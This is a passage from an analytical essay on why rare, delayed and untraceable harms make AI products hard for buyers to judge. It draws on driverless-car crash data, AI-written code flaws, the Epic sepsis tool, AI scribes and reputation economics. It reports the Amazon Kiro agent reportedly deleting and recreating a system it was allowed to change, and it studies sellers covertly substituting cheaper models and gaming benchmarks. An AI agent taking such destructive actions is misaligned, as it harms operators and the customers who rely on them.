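Even if every failure is reported, buyers can't work out the failure rate without a count of the tasks. US law requires companies that run driverless cars to report crashes but not the miles the cars drive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, reviewed the federal reports for 2021 to 2024. According to its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), 159 of the crashes were serious enough that a reasonable person would have told the police.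 Of these, 89 involved cars run by Waymo, 50 by Cruise, 10 by Zoox and 10 by other companies. These totals don't show whether Waymo or Cruise was safer, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. The IIHS researchers conclude that nobody can know the other companies' crash rates.

Crash reports without mileage can still show how the types of crashes differ between driverless cars and human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) makes this comparison for automated driving systems (ADS), using reports from every company that files them. It can show that driverless cars have relatively few crashes of one type, but not that they have few crashes overall. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) estimates incidents per mile by combining a public database of driverless-car incidents with data on 23.4 million autonomous miles driven in California. The number of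 incidents rose very slightly over time and the number per mile fell, but neither trend was distinguishable from chance. The estimate is also imperfect because the database includes incidents outside California, while the mileage data does not cover other places.

Buyers also use the same product for different things. Suppose hospitals favour vendor A and furniture shops favour vendor B, and that hospital questions are ten times as likely to make any agent fail. The pooled failure counts would then be equal, and B's customers would conclude that they had been right to buy the cheaper product. Driving offers a measured example, because human drivers provide a baseline for each place. By the figures Waymo uses, people have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the kinds of street its cars use in San Francisco, and 1.95 in Phoenix, so two equally good fleets, one in each city, would have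 very different records. Crash rates also vary with the time of day. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues calculated in *Do time of day and day of week matter* that human drivers who kept to the same places and times as Waymo's cars would crash between 1.41 and 1.71 times as often as the average driver. Nobody has worked out a comparable correction for shoppers' questions.

Frequent updates also shrink the pool of data. If the vendor replaces the underlying model every month, the retailer gets only 2,000 conversations with each version. A thousand retailers together could still compare A and B, because they would see about 200 failures a month from B and 20 from A. Ten retailers would see two from B and usually none from A, which is too few to tell them apart before the next version arrives. They can combine results across versions only by assuming that the new one is no worse. Waymo pools the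 miles from all its software releases because splitting them up would weaken the statistics. It relies on separate checks before release to judge whether each new version is safe.

The most serious obstacle is a flaw that affects every customer at once. The calculations so far treat each task as independent, but B's thousand customers all run the same software. A single weakness, such as a form of words that makes the agent hand over customer records, could go unnoticed by all of them until someone discovers it. Suppose B's average failure rate is still 1 in 10,000, but the failures arrive together. In any period of two and a half months, there is a 5% chance of a disaster that causes 10,000 failures across the thousand customers and costs them a billion dollars, and otherwise nothing fails. The average is still 500 failures per period. But in nineteen periods out of twenty, the buyers would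 pool five million tasks, find no failures, and calculate from the rule of three that the rate was below about 1 in 1.7 million.

If a disaster would hit all customers at once, a trouble-free period gives buyers only one observation, not five million. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of such a disaster is under 5% per period, they would need 59 trouble-free periods, or about twelve years. Pooling records across customers doesn't help, because all the customers are exposed to the same event. Switching to a deployer that uses the same provider's model doesn't help either. Insurers also worry about such disasters, because all their claims would arrive together.

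### The evidence from driverless cars

Researchers have worked hardest on these problems in driving, which has advantages that AI agents lack. The human failure rate is known, companies must report crashes, and at least one company counts its miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

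Estimating the death rate to within 20% is harder. Kalra and Paddock calculated that researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths. If the cars caused deaths at the same rate as human drivers, that would require 8.8 billion miles of driving, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 400 years. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 test cars and had covered about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not establish safety before the public started using the cars. They were more hopeful about injuries and crashes in general, which are more common, because a few million miles without failure could support a claim about them.

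The obvious way to get more miles is to let more cars carry passengers. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) noted that it might be impossible to gauge safety accurately until a great many driverless cars were on the road. Ten thousand cars would cover the 275 million miles in about six weeks, but the public would be taking part in the test.

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock called for. Studies published along the way reached firm conclusions about common outcomes first and rarer ones later, as the statistics predict.

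| Driverless miles | Source of the comparison | Outcome | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Waymo's researchers, 2024 | Any reported injury | 80% lower |
| About 50 million | IIHS | Any injury | 81% lower |
| 127 million | Scanlon and colleagues | Serious or fatal injury | 90% lower |
| 271.3 million | Waymo | Serious or fatal injury | 95% lower |

The 2024 study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, as did its successor, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). The successor covered 56.7 million miles, which included enough crashes to sort into eleven types, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The later, larger figures come from Waymo's own website, which uses the same methods and lets anyone download the data.

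Most of this evidence comes from the seller. The IIHS study is valuable because its researchers decided for themselves which crashes counted, although they too had to take the mileage from Waymo. They found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. The cars had 76% fewer in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers also found a reduction in injury crashes close to the 82% Waymo reports.

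The result for serious injuries also looks solid, though it rests on very few events. Going by Waymo's percentages, its cars had about three crashes with a serious or fatal injury, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Three crashes are consistent with a true average between about 0.6 and 8.8, and even 8.8 is far below 58. One gap in the data is that Waymo needs a police report to place a crash in this category and marks it as "unknown" until it has one. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars have driven relatively little, and none of its cities gets much snow.

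Waymo does not report deaths separately because, it says, it has not yet driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles. A fleet with no deaths over that distance would narrowly fail their test, and a fleet with one death would need about 435 million miles to pass. The national rate also includes freeways and rural roads, so it is only a rough guide to city streets.

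With numbers this small, it matters a lot who caused each crash. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Waymo's statistics cautiously count every such crash regardless of fault, so one reckless driver who rams a Waymo could determine whether the fleet looks safer than human drivers in the category that matters most.

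Researchers can study deaths indirectly. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the drivers with its own software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are helpful, but they cover only the kinds of fatal crash that human drivers already have, not any new kinds the software might introduce.

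The other indirect method is to infer deaths from injuries. But a technology that caused deaths and hardly any serious injuries would look much too safe if researchers counted only the injuries, which is partly why Waymo's serious-injury category includes deaths. Improvement in one kind of crash also doesn't guarantee the same improvement in another. Waymo reports 96% fewer intersection crashes with injuries than human drivers, but only 48% fewer rear-end crashes with injuries.

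Injury crashes are a reasonable guide to a car's risk of fatal ones, because a fatal crash is often the same mistake at a higher speed. But a customer-service agent leaking an address is not a more severe version of it giving a wrong delivery date. The wrong date may come from an out-of-date stock list and the leak from a fraudster's carefully worded request, in which case fixing the stock list would not prevent the leak.

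## Harms that surface late or cannot be traced to one system

In the comparison of vendors A and B, the retailer sees every serious failure as soon as it happens and knows which product caused it. Car crashes come close to meeting both conditions. But a shopper who gets wrong advice about a warranty may discover the mistake only when the sofa breaks two years later, and by then the retailer may not know which product gave the advice.

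### Use before the first warning

Suppose an agent handles $r$ conversations a month and a harm takes $L$ months to surface. Between the first harmful conversation and the first warning, the agent will have another

$$r \times L$$

conversations. For the furniture retailer, with 2,000 conversations a month and a lag of two years, that is 48,000. If 1% of them repeat the wrong warranty advice, 480 more shoppers are relying on it when the first complaint arrives.

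Pooling records doesn't shorten the delay between a failure and its discovery. If a failure happens once in 100,000 conversations and surfaces after two years, a thousand retailers that each handle 2,000 conversations a month would have their first failure within days but wouldn't learn of it for two years. By then they would have had 48 million conversations and about 480 failures. With the same fault and the same delay, a widely used product does more damage before the first warning than a rarely used one.

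The seller may also have replaced the product by then. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, according to its *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reported that the company would remove the model from ChatGPT and two related products on 14 October, 174 days after its release. Its successor, GPT-5.6, was due to be retired on 23 December. TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it will generally retire models "two generations back".

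If people use a model evenly over a life of $T$ days and a harm takes $L$ days to surface, the share of harms that surface while the model is still on offer is

$$1 - \frac{L}{T}.$$

If a model is available in ChatGPT for 174 days and causes harm at a steady rate, 83% of the harms would surface while users can still choose it if each takes 30 days to appear, and 48% would if each takes 90 days. If each takes six months, all of them would surface after the model is withdrawn.

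Firms that reach a model through its API, the interface that lets other software use it, have more time. GPT-5.5 stayed available through the API, and TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) found that it still had no API shutdown date on 1 December. GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, was due to shut down in the API after 16 months, still less than the two years the warranty advice takes to surface.

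A late warning is still useful if the new model has the same fault, or if the fault suggests the vendor is careless in general. The vendor will probably say it has fixed the problem, though, and the retailer can't check that from experience for another two years.

### Flaws in AI-written code

Security flaws in software often surface late. A program with a flaw runs as well as one without until an attacker finds the flaw, so a firm that has bought an AI coding tool sees working software and is satisfied.

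For *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) collected 7,703 files from the code-sharing site GitHub that explicitly credited an AI tool, which was ChatGPT in more than nine cases out of ten. They looked for flaws listed in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of the kinds of mistake that make software insecure, and found at least one in 12.1% of the files.

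This rate counts flaws rather than break-ins. Some of the listed weaknesses are harmless where they occur, and people write insecure code too. Programmers who credit an AI tool in a public file may also differ from those who don't. But the rate can be used to estimate how many flaws might build up unnoticed. If a firm added 100 AI-written files a month, with flaws at this rate, and the first flaw took two years to come to light, the firm would have about 290 flawed files by then.

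How long flaws in AI-written code last depends partly on the buyer. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) used a detection method to separate AI-written from human-written code in the top 1,000 GitHub projects and in more than 7,000 code changes linked to publicly recorded vulnerabilities. Programmers mostly used AI for routine work such as tests and documentation, and still wrote most of the core logic and security-critical settings themselves. Where people reviewed the AI's changes only superficially, its flaws lasted longer and spread to more files.

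Satisfied buyers may review an AI product's output least, and so may take longer to notice harm. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes earlier research in which developers trusted AI output too much, skipped critical review and rated AI-generated code as more secure than human-written code, despite evidence to the contrary.

*AI Code in the Wild* also found nearly identical insecure passages in unrelated projects, which suggests that they came from the same AI models. An attacker who discovers one such passage can search for the others. Many firms could therefore go years without an incident and then be attacked in the same week, much as one disaster strikes all of vendor B's customers at once.

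### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's sepsis tool was already in use at hundreds of American hospitals when outside researchers reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021 that it missed two thirds of cases. The researchers, from the University of Michigan, had tested it on 38,455 patient stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019.

The tool raised an alert in 18% of the stays, yet it missed about 1,700 of the roughly 2,550 in which the patient developed sepsis. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, it gave the first a higher risk score 63% of the time. Random scoring would do so 50% of the time, and Epic had reported between 76% and 83%.

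A sepsis case that the tool missed looks like any other, so a hospital running a pilot would have had to compare the alerts with doctors' eventual diagnoses to find the missed cases. Doctors noticed the false alarms without such a comparison because each one interrupted them. Publication also added a delay, as the Michigan team's study came out twenty months after the last hospital stay it covered.

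In 2022 Epic overhauled the model and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' records before using it. Criticism seems to have improved the product, which is a point in favour of market discipline, but only years after hospitals had started using it. The change also made the Michigan figures out of date. If each hospital trains its own version, one hospital's results are a weaker guide to how well the tool will work at another.

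### Tracing a false medical note

Even when a harm surfaces promptly, a buyer learns about the product from it only if someone connects the two. An article in the National Law Review describes a hypothetical case involving an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. The scribe invents a critical detail, the doctor doesn't catch it, and the patient dies after a wrong diagnosis. The invented detail might be a fall that the patient never mentioned, which leads the doctor to attribute the patient's chest pain to bruising before the patient dies of a heart attack.

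The clinic can't count this harm against the scribe until someone notices it. People also die of heart attacks after good care, so a death may not raise suspicion. If this patient dies at another hospital, the doctors there may have no reason to look at the clinic's notes, and the clinic may never hear of the death.

If the family complains, the clinic has to work out whether the scribe caused the harm. The doctor may not remember whether the patient mentioned a fall. A recording would settle this, but there are privacy reasons not to keep one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe a note-taking tool for meetings that deletes the audio once the notes are ready. That tool is not a medical scribe, but a clinic whose scribe worked the same way would have only the false note. Even proof that the note was false would not show that the scribe caused the harm, because the doctor might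 have diagnosed bruising anyway.

The clinic must then find the component at fault. The microphone may have picked up a conversation in the corridor, the speech-recognition software may have transcribed a word incorrectly, or the language model may have made up the fall when it wrote the summary. Or the software that files notes may have put another patient's history in this patient's record. Several companies may have supplied these components.

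The National Law Review article treats the case as ordinary malpractice if the doctor read the AI scribe's false note and missed the error. It finds liability less clear if the note fills in a prescription automatically, with no doctor involved. The scribe's vendor might also be liable, although its contract may cap what the clinic can recover.

A clinic choosing between AI scribes doesn't need to decide who is to blame for an error, because a doctor can be entirely at fault for missing a mistake that a better scribe would not have made. In practice, though, an inquiry that blames the doctor is likely to stop there, and the clinic will then retrain the doctor and renew its contract for the scribe.

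Gaps at each stage add up. If each of these four questions gets a clear answer 70% of the time when the previous one did, the clinic will trace only

$$0.7^4 \approx 24\%$$

of the harms to a product and a responsible party. Applied to the two vendors, this would make a clean record much less informative. A retailer that sees every failure needs about 32,700 clean tasks to bring the chance that it has vendor B down to 5%. If it could trace only 24% of the failures from either vendor, it would need about 136,000, or more than five and a half years at 2,000 tasks a month.

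### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro

An incident at Amazon in December 2025 raises the same questions. It involved Kiro, an AI coding agent that Amazon's engineers use and that Amazon also sells by subscription. The Financial Times reported the incident, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, allowed Kiro to make some changes, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate" what it was working on. A system that customers used was interrupted for 13 hours.

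In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. It said that the interruption affected only a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer enquired about it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon objects even to the word "outage". The company also told the Financial Times that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence, since the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. Gizmodo replied that a person could have made this mistake, but that in this case the AI agent made it.

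Both accounts could be true. An engineer's overly broad access could have made the deletion possible, and the agent could still have initiated it. Whether Kiro made the incident more likely depends on what an engineer with the same access would have done that day, and neither account can establish that. Amazon has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation that clears Kiro, and the newspaper's sources are anonymous. Amazon says it now requires a second person to review access to live systems, a sensible precaution under either account.

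Another dispute followed in March 2026, when the Financial Times linked AI-written code to outages of Amazon's shopping site. In a second statement, Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, that its cause was unrelated to AI, and that the newspaper had corrected some of its claims. Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* dates the two rebuttals to 20 February and 11 March. But Fortune (2026) reports that internal Amazon documents, seen by CNBC and the Financial Times, had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, that reference was gone before the meeting the document was prepared for.

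The deletion may have corrected a mistake about the cause in the first draft, but a firm deciding whether to buy Kiro cannot tell. Amazon built the agent, used it and ran the systems it changed, so it presumably has records that could settle much of the argument. Outsiders have only Amazon's statements and what the newspaper's sources said.

### Small increases in common errors

An AI system can also do harm by making a common error slightly more common. Unlike the Amazon case, this leaves no particular event to argue about. Suppose that 2% of a clinic's notes contain a serious error without the scribe and 2.2% with it. If the scribe prevents no errors, 20 of every 22 serious errors in the notes it helps to write would have happened anyway, so the chance that it caused any particular one is about 9%. A patient could not show that the scribe more likely than not caused the error, which is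 one reason some lawmakers have considered legal presumptions of causation.

The clinic could still detect the increase by comparing a group of visits that used the scribe with a group that didn't. The number of visits it needs in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two error rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, at which a harmless scribe would set off a false alarm one time in twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the increase if it is real. With error rates of 2% and 2.2%,

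$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0196 + 0.0215)}{0.002^2} \approx 80{,}600.$$

The table shows how quickly the task gets harder as the increase shrinks, assuming a clinic with 2,000 visits a month that uses the scribe in half of them.

| Error rate with the scribe, against 2% without | Visits needed in each group | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1,140 | 5 weeks |
| 3% | 3,800 | 4 months |
| 2.2% | 80,600 | 6.7 years |
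| 2.1% | 315,000 | 26 years |

A clinic would soon notice an AI scribe that doubled the rate of serious errors. It would almost certainly miss a rise from 2% to 2.2%, although over a million visits this means 2,000 extra serious errors. Detecting a rise half as large takes roughly four times as many visits.

Pooling data from a thousand clinics of the same size would help, because together they would have enough visits in less than three days. Someone would still have to check about 161,000 notes against what patients said, because errors in the notes aren't evident without that comparison. The vendor's customers would also have to agree on what counts as a serious error.

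Differences in use can mislead buyers here, as they can with pooled failure counts. If doctors choose the scribe more often for complicated patients, whose notes would contain errors 2.2% of the time even without it, a harmless scribe would look harmful. A larger sample would only make the clinics more confident in this wrong conclusion.

### Not knowing which model answered

All these methods assume that buyers know which model they have been using, and often they do not. The Decoder reported in 2026 that OpenAI was updating GPT-5.5 Instant to make its answers easier to read and less reliant on long bulleted lists. OpenAI kept the model's name and announced the change, but a retailer whose vendor builds on a provider's model will hear about such an update only if the vendor passes the news on.

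A single name can also cover several models. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 in ChatGPT's main chat window in October 2026, most paying customers got GPT-6 Sol and free users got GPT-6 Luna. Two people comparing their experiences of "GPT-6" may therefore be talking about different systems. OpenAI's release notes for ChatGPT list new or updated models on six dates between 22 September and 26 October.

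Users notice some of these changes. TechRadar quotes a subscriber who planned to cancel over the loss of GPT-5.6 because the newer models were "not even close" on intelligence and nuance. That subscriber could see the difference in everyday answers, but nobody could tell from those answers whether a new model leaked customers' addresses twice as often as the old one.

Sometimes the seller may be hiding the change. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines model substitution, where a company sells access to one model but secretly answers with a cheaper one. The substitute might be a smaller model from the same family or a quantized copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely and so costs less to run. A company might also reroute requests just because the advertised model is busy. The researchers tested whether customers could detect these substitutions,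 but did not measure how often sellers make them.

Asking the model what it is doesn't work well. Models usually named their family and developer correctly, but gave reliable answers about their size or precision less than 5% of the time. A seller can also instruct a model to claim to be another one. In earlier work, software trained to recognise models by their writing style told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. When Cai and colleagues used it to distinguish full models from their quantized copies, it was right about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

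Benchmarks were little better at detecting when a seller had substituted a cheaper model. On a widely used set of multiple-choice questions, a version of Meta's Llama 3 model scored 78.2% and its quantized copy scored 77.8%. On a set of difficult science questions, the copy scored higher than the original. A dishonest seller could also recognise well-known test questions, send those to the advertised model and use the cheaper one for everything else.

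A statistical test that compares many answers from the two sources was more promising for large models but easy to evade. When only a fifth of the answers came from the quantized copy, the test did no better than chance. It can also wrongly flag an honest seller, because the same model gives somewhat different answers on different computer systems. Cai and colleagues sent 100 requests to commercial services and to their own copies of two models, with randomness turned off, and the outputs never matched exactly.

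The strongest software method uses log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each word or fragment of its output. They are sensitive to small changes in the model. But some sellers don't release them, and the customer also needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, which they can't get if the developer keeps the model private.

Cai and colleagues saw more promise in special hardware that can certify which model it is running. In their test, it reduced the system's text output by less than 3% when 64 requests arrived at once. But the seller has to agree to install it, and customers have to trust the chip maker.

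*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a test for whether a relay, a middleman that passes customers' requests on to a model, has switched the model. The test builds a statistical fingerprint of each model from a trusted connection and checks whether the relay's answers fit. The trials cover 16 models from ten families and include relays that switch models for only some requests. Even a perfect test of this kind would show the retailer only that the model had changed, and the replacement could be less safe, equally safe or safer.

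### What buyers can reconstruct

A buyer can prepare for late and disputed harms by keeping records. A useful log contains each request, the documents the model drew on, its answer, the model version, and any actions the agent took, with the permissions it used. If the retailer has kept all this for two years, it can look up what the agent told the shopper with the broken sofa and see whether the wrong warranty terms were in an out-of-date document or only in the agent's answer. A clinic would need the recording, the scribe's draft and the note the doctor signed to establish whether the scribe invented the fall and whether the doctor changed anything.

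The log has to last longer than the harm takes to surface. If the retailer deletes its logs after ninety days, it will have nothing to look up when the sofa breaks. But keeping recordings of patients for years creates other risks, including leaks. If only the vendor keeps the logs, the buyer depends for evidence on the party it may want to blame. The log also normally records the model name that the seller supplied, which would be false if the seller had substituted another model.

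A log cannot show what would have happened without the error. It can prove that the note was false, but not that the doctor would have recognised the heart attack from an accurate note.

The retailer can learn more about an error like the one the sofa shopper encountered by running the conversation again. This requires version pinning, which means requesting a particular dated version of a model, such as OpenAI's August 2025 release of GPT-5, rather than the current one. The retailer could then put the same question to that version several hundred times. If the agent gave the wrong terms in a third of the answers, the retailer would know that the original mistake was not a one-off, and it could try the same question on a rival's product.

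Pinned versions expire, however. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to move faster. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. Requests to a retired version return an error, although OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for continued access. A firm that runs a downloadable model on its own machines can keep a copy for as long as it likes. Pinning fixes only the model, so a vendor can still change the agent's instructions, documents and tools. A retailer that stays on an old version to preserve evidence may also miss safety improvements in the new one.

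OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both their current model and its replacement, and compare the outputs, before they switch. This is a good way to find common problems, but by the rule of three, 300 requests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1%.

A controlled comparison can measure a system's average effect even when no single harm can be traced to it. The clinic would choose at random which visits use the scribe, so the two groups of visits would otherwise differ only by chance. If the visits with the scribe have more errors than chance would explain, the scribe is the likely cause, even though nobody can tell which patients it harmed. A retailer could compare two vendors' agents in the same way.

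The comparison needs the numbers in the table above, and it must follow both groups for as long as the harm takes to surface. If a retailer had started such a test the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and followed its first shoppers for two years, it would get its first results in April 2028, eighteen months after the model was due to leave ChatGPT.

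## When a seller's reputation makes safety pay

Even buyers who learn slowly may give sellers enough reason to invest in safety. A vendor that skips safety work saves money now but risks losing customers later, so it may take care even though no customer can check. The comparison of vendors A and B treated their safety as fixed, but in the models that follow, the seller chooses how much to spend on it.

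### Why good quality has to cost extra

Klein and Leffler assume that no court enforces promises about quality, that sellers care only about money, and that a cheated buyer tells every other buyer, so the seller loses all its later sales. Even then, sellers will cheat if competition has pushed the price of a good product down to its cost, because they give up no profit when future sales stop. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the lowest quality.

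A seller stays honest as long as its price is far enough above cost that the margins on all its future sales are together worth more than the one-off gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler liken this margin to "protection money" that buyers pay to get what they were promised.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, worked out how far above its cost each level of quality has to sell. The working-paper version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), gives the rule as

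$$p(q) = c(q) + r\,[c(q) - c(q_0)],$$

where $c(q)$ is the cost of supplying quality $q$, $q_0$ is the lowest quality on the market, and $r$ is the interest rate over the time that buyers take to notice a change in quality. The term in brackets is what the seller would save by cutting quality to the minimum. In the earlier example, a good agent cost 70 to supply and a bad one 30. If these are monthly costs, interest is 1% a month and buyers notice quality after a month, the good agent has to sell for 70.40. If they take two years, the interest adds up to 27% and the price has to be about 80.80.

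Shapiro treats low visibility in the same way as delay, and both raise the premium. His example is safety features, which buyers may find hard to detect even after purchase. Because of the higher premium, some buyers switch to a lower quality or buy nothing, although they would have paid the better product's cost without the premium.

The premium also repays the seller for building its reputation. In Shapiro's model, a newcomer has to sell at the price of the lowest-quality product until buyers learn its product's quality. A careful new vendor would therefore charge 30 a month for an agent that costs it 70. If buyers took two years to notice the quality, the vendor would lose 960 on each customer before it could raise its price.

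### How rare, late and untraced harms raise the premium

A simple illustration shows what happens to the premium when harms have the features that make AI safety hard to judge. Suppose that a vendor can save $s$ by skipping some safety work for a month. This adds $h$ to the chance of a serious harm. The harm surfaces $d$ months later, someone traces it to the vendor with probability $a$, and from the following month nobody buys from that vendor again. Let $m$ be the vendor's monthly margin when it takes care, and let $D$ be the value today of a dollar it will receive next month. The lost sales are then worth

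$$m\,(D^{d+1} + D^{d+2} + \dots) = \frac{m\,D^{d+1}}{1-D}.$$

The vendor loses this amount with probability $ha$, so it takes care only if $ha$ times the loss is at least $s$. Rearranged, the condition is

$$m \ge \frac{s\,(1-D)}{h\,a\,D^{d+1}}.$$

If skipping the work always caused a harm, and customers always traced it to the vendor at once, this would be the same as Shapiro's rule, because $(1-D)/D$ is the monthly interest rate. A smaller chance of harm raises the required margin above the one in his rule. The table shows the monthly margin the vendor needs for each dollar a month it could save by skipping the work.

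| Extra chance of harm | Share traced | Delay | $D$ | Margin needed per $1 saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | All | None | 0.99 | $0.02 |
| 0.001 | All | None | 0.99 | $10.10 |
| 0.001 | A quarter | None | 0.99 | About $40 |
| 0.001 | A quarter | 24 months | 0.99 | About $51 |
| 0.001 | A quarter | 24 months | 0.95 | About $720 |

Rarity makes the biggest difference. The delay adds only about a quarter to the margin a patient vendor needs, if that vendor values a dollar a year from now at 89 cents. The same delay more than triples the margin needed by a vendor with $D = 0.95$, which values that dollar at 54 cents, perhaps because it may run out of money first.

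These margins can be more than any buyer would pay. The good agent is worth 100 to the retailer and the bad one 40. If the retailer can get the bad one at its cost of 30, it gains 10, so it will pay at most 90 for the good one. That leaves the good vendor a margin of 20, while cutting corners would save it 40. With $D = 0.99$, the condition holds only if cutting corners adds at least 2 percentage points to the monthly chance of a harm that customers notice and trace at once. If they trace a quarter of the harms and each takes two years to surface, the minimum rises to about 10 points. For rarer harms, no price both keeps the vendor careful and attracts the retailer. Klein and Leffler accept that this can happen and that the market may then supply only the lower quality.

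Reputation gives a much stronger incentive to be careful in the case of vendors A and B, where buyers see every failure and know whose it is. Suppose that B saves $2 a task by being less careful than A, or $4,000 a month on the retailer's 2,000 tasks. Its lower standard raises the monthly chance of at least one failure from 2% to 18%. By the formula, a margin of only $250 a month, or about 13 cents a task, would be enough for B to take as much care as A. The true figure is nearer 37 cents, because even a careful vendor will lose the retailer to bad luck after about four years, which makes the customer less valuable. Even so, a margin of 37 cents a task is enough to make it worth spending $2 a task on safety.

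The most important assumption behind all these results is that a traced harm ends all of the vendor's sales. If it ended only a tenth of them, every figure in the table would be ten times as high, and evidence is needed to establish how customers really react. The formula also leaves out damages, and it is based on the assumptions that the vendor expects to stay in business and that a disgraced vendor cannot start again under another name. Klein and Leffler show that if everyone knows when a seller will close, no premium can keep it honest in its last period, and buyers who realise this stop paying for quality well before then. If buyers know only that the seller will close some day, a premium can still keep it honest.

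A seller that loses its reputation can also lose no more than its future margins. It loses the same amount whether the harm costs its customers $100,000 or a billion dollars, so it has a reason to neglect the largest risks. A judgment-proof firm, which cannot pay the damages it owes, has a similar reason.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws the same general conclusion, that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. It adds that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. That raises $s$ in the formula, because skipping the tests then avoids the loss of business as well as the cost of the tests.

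*Quality-Ensuring Profits* argues that sellers may keep quality up even without repeat purchases if some buyers can see quality before paying, because sellers want those buyers' business. A bank that tests AI agents thoroughly before signing a contract might therefore protect a furniture retailer that buys the same product, though only from flaws that the bank's tests can find.

### Good news and bad news

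In the illustration, a reputation is either intact or destroyed. *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013) studies how a firm's incentive to invest changes as its reputation rises and falls. In the model, as described in a January 2010 working version of the paper, a product is either good or bad. The firm's reputation is the probability buyers assign to the product being good, and they pay more when that probability is higher. Quality stays the same until a random shock makes it obsolete, and the firm's investment at that moment determines the chance that the next version is good. For an AI agent, the shock might be a change of the underlying model. Buyers can't see the quality or the investment, and learn only from news.

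Suppose first that buyers get news only of breakthroughs, which a bad product cannot produce. A breakthrough convinces every buyer that the product is good, so it helps a firm with a poor reputation much more than one that buyers already trust. Firms therefore invest while their reputation is low and ease off once it is high. A firm's starting reputation makes no difference in the long run.

If buyers learn only from breakdowns, which only a bad product can produce, a firm's incentive to invest in quality instead grows with its reputation. A breakdown wipes out that reputation, so a trusted firm has much to lose and a distrusted one almost nothing. Firms invest only if their reputation is above some cutoff, and those below it can get stuck there. Buyers pay less to a firm they expect to neglect quality, which weakens its incentive to invest. Two firms with the same technology can then end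 up with very different reputations because one had an early breakdown. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn cite a study of eBay sellers by Cabral and Hortaçsu that fits this pattern. Sellers who received negative feedback became more likely to receive more of it, and more likely to leave.

An AI vendor's everyday performance produces good news, since an agent that handles difficult delivery questions well will impress a retailer within weeks, but news about safety is mostly bad. A new vendor that few buyers trust therefore has a strong reason to spend on performance and a weak one to spend on preventing rare failures. An established vendor has more reason to protect its record, but may lose that reason after a scandal. New vendors also have reason to be careful if buyers give them the benefit of the doubt, because a failure could lose them that trust.

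The argument for trusting established vendors weakens when safe products also fail occasionally, as vendor A's does. If a failure is ten times as likely from an unsafe vendor, one failure cuts the chance that a vendor is safe from 50% to 9%, but only from 99% to 91% if the vendor starts with a strong reputation. Buyers will therefore attribute a famous vendor's first failure to bad luck. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn find that when news is ambiguous in this way, the immediate rewards for quality are greatest for firms of middling reputation. If investment is cheap enough, there is always an equilibrium in which firms invest until their reputation is very high and then stop. Where buyers get only ambiguous bad news, there are also equilibria in which firms with the lowest reputations have stopped investing.

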